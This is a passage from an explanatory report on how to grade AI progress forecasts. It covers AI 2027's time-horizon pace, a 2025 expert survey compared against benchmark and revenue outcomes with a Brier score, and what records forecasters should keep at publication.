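The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast one checks. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the AI 2027 group originally published, but that curve contained an error. The horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 model in which AI 2027's dates come true. The first figure is the fair grade for the forecast readers saw, while the second is a better test of the model. The group reported both, but a less scrupulous forecaster could have reported only the second.

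#### From 65% to between 70% and 90%

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%, but some or all of the rise may come from changes in its method rather than faster AI progress. The group removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the low-scoring one for SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025. It also began to estimate separately how much AI speeds up research with public models and with companies' internal models. Removing a low grade raises the average even if the pace of progress hasn't changed. Grading both dates by the same method would show how much of the rise came from faster progress.

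A pace also can't describe events that never happen. In the scenario, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together in mid-2026 and prioritizes acquiring compute. The group thinks it would have heard if this had happened, and counts that part as more of a miss. Calling it "late" would assume that China will eventually do it.

The pace of events also does not test the probabilities behind the scenario. If events move at 65% of the scenario's speed, 2027 could have been either the most likely year when the forecast was made or a poor guess. Checking whether forecasters give good probabilities requires comparing many forecasts with their outcomes.

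### What forecasters expected for 2025

Epoch AI reviewed a survey by the AI Digest in which 421 people forecast how AI would develop during 2025. Most worked in AI and were early in their careers, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans.

| | Known when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
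| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
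| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on two of the five benchmarks and underestimated revenue by almost half. These were not conditional forecasts, but the revenue miss can still be divided in the same way. The $4.7 billion starting point was partly out of date, and Epoch AI puts the true figure at the end of 2024 nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point, but revenue grew 4.75-fold. The old starting point made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36 and the underestimate of growth by a further factor of 1.4, which multiply to give the whole miss.

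The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. A common way to score such forecasts, the Brier score, squares the difference between each probability and the result, counting a yes as 1, and takes the average:

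(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. But three questions are far too few to judge anybody by. A fourth question, about persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped that category during the year.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so a year of benchmark results did little to settle which group was right about the longer term. Some people with long timelines expect rapid progress on benchmarks but doubt that it means much outside the benchmarks.

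### What to record at publication

Nobody can rerun a forecast unless its publisher kept the model and the assumed path. For the example at the start of this section, the record might look like this:

| | Entry |
|---|---|
| Path | Compute in the largest known training run doubles in 2027 and again in 2028 |
| Model | An archived copy of the code and settings, starting from a 50% time horizon of 10 hours |
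| Probability of the condition | 40% |
| Rule | The condition holds if a named outside group estimates total growth of between 3.5 and 4.5 times. Otherwise, rerun the archived model on the estimate |

The assumed path has to be specific enough to be replaced with the real one. A forecast that assumes only "current trends" lets forecasters decide later which trends they meant. The record should also name the source and version of each measurement, because sources change. For example, METR has revised its set of tasks, and the AI Futures Project had to adjust its grade to account for the revision. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026) documents the tools used in the Bank of England's evaluation, which compare old forecasts with rival models using only the data available at the time.

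When a group publishes a probability for its condition, readers can check that probability as well as the model. If the group gives "no slowdown" an 80% chance in ten separate forecasts and the condition holds in only three, it is bad at predicting slowdowns, even if its conditional forecasts are accurate. A group that gives no probability can reply that it never claimed the condition was likely.

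The rule matters most for conditions about policy, such as the AI Futures Project's "as fast as is technically feasible". The group could have added that this condition fails if a leading company stops training its most capable model for more than 60 days for non-technical reasons. With that addition, the forecasts would still have applied after OpenAI's two-week pause in the summer. The condition would have failed if the company's open-ended pause in September lasted until late November.
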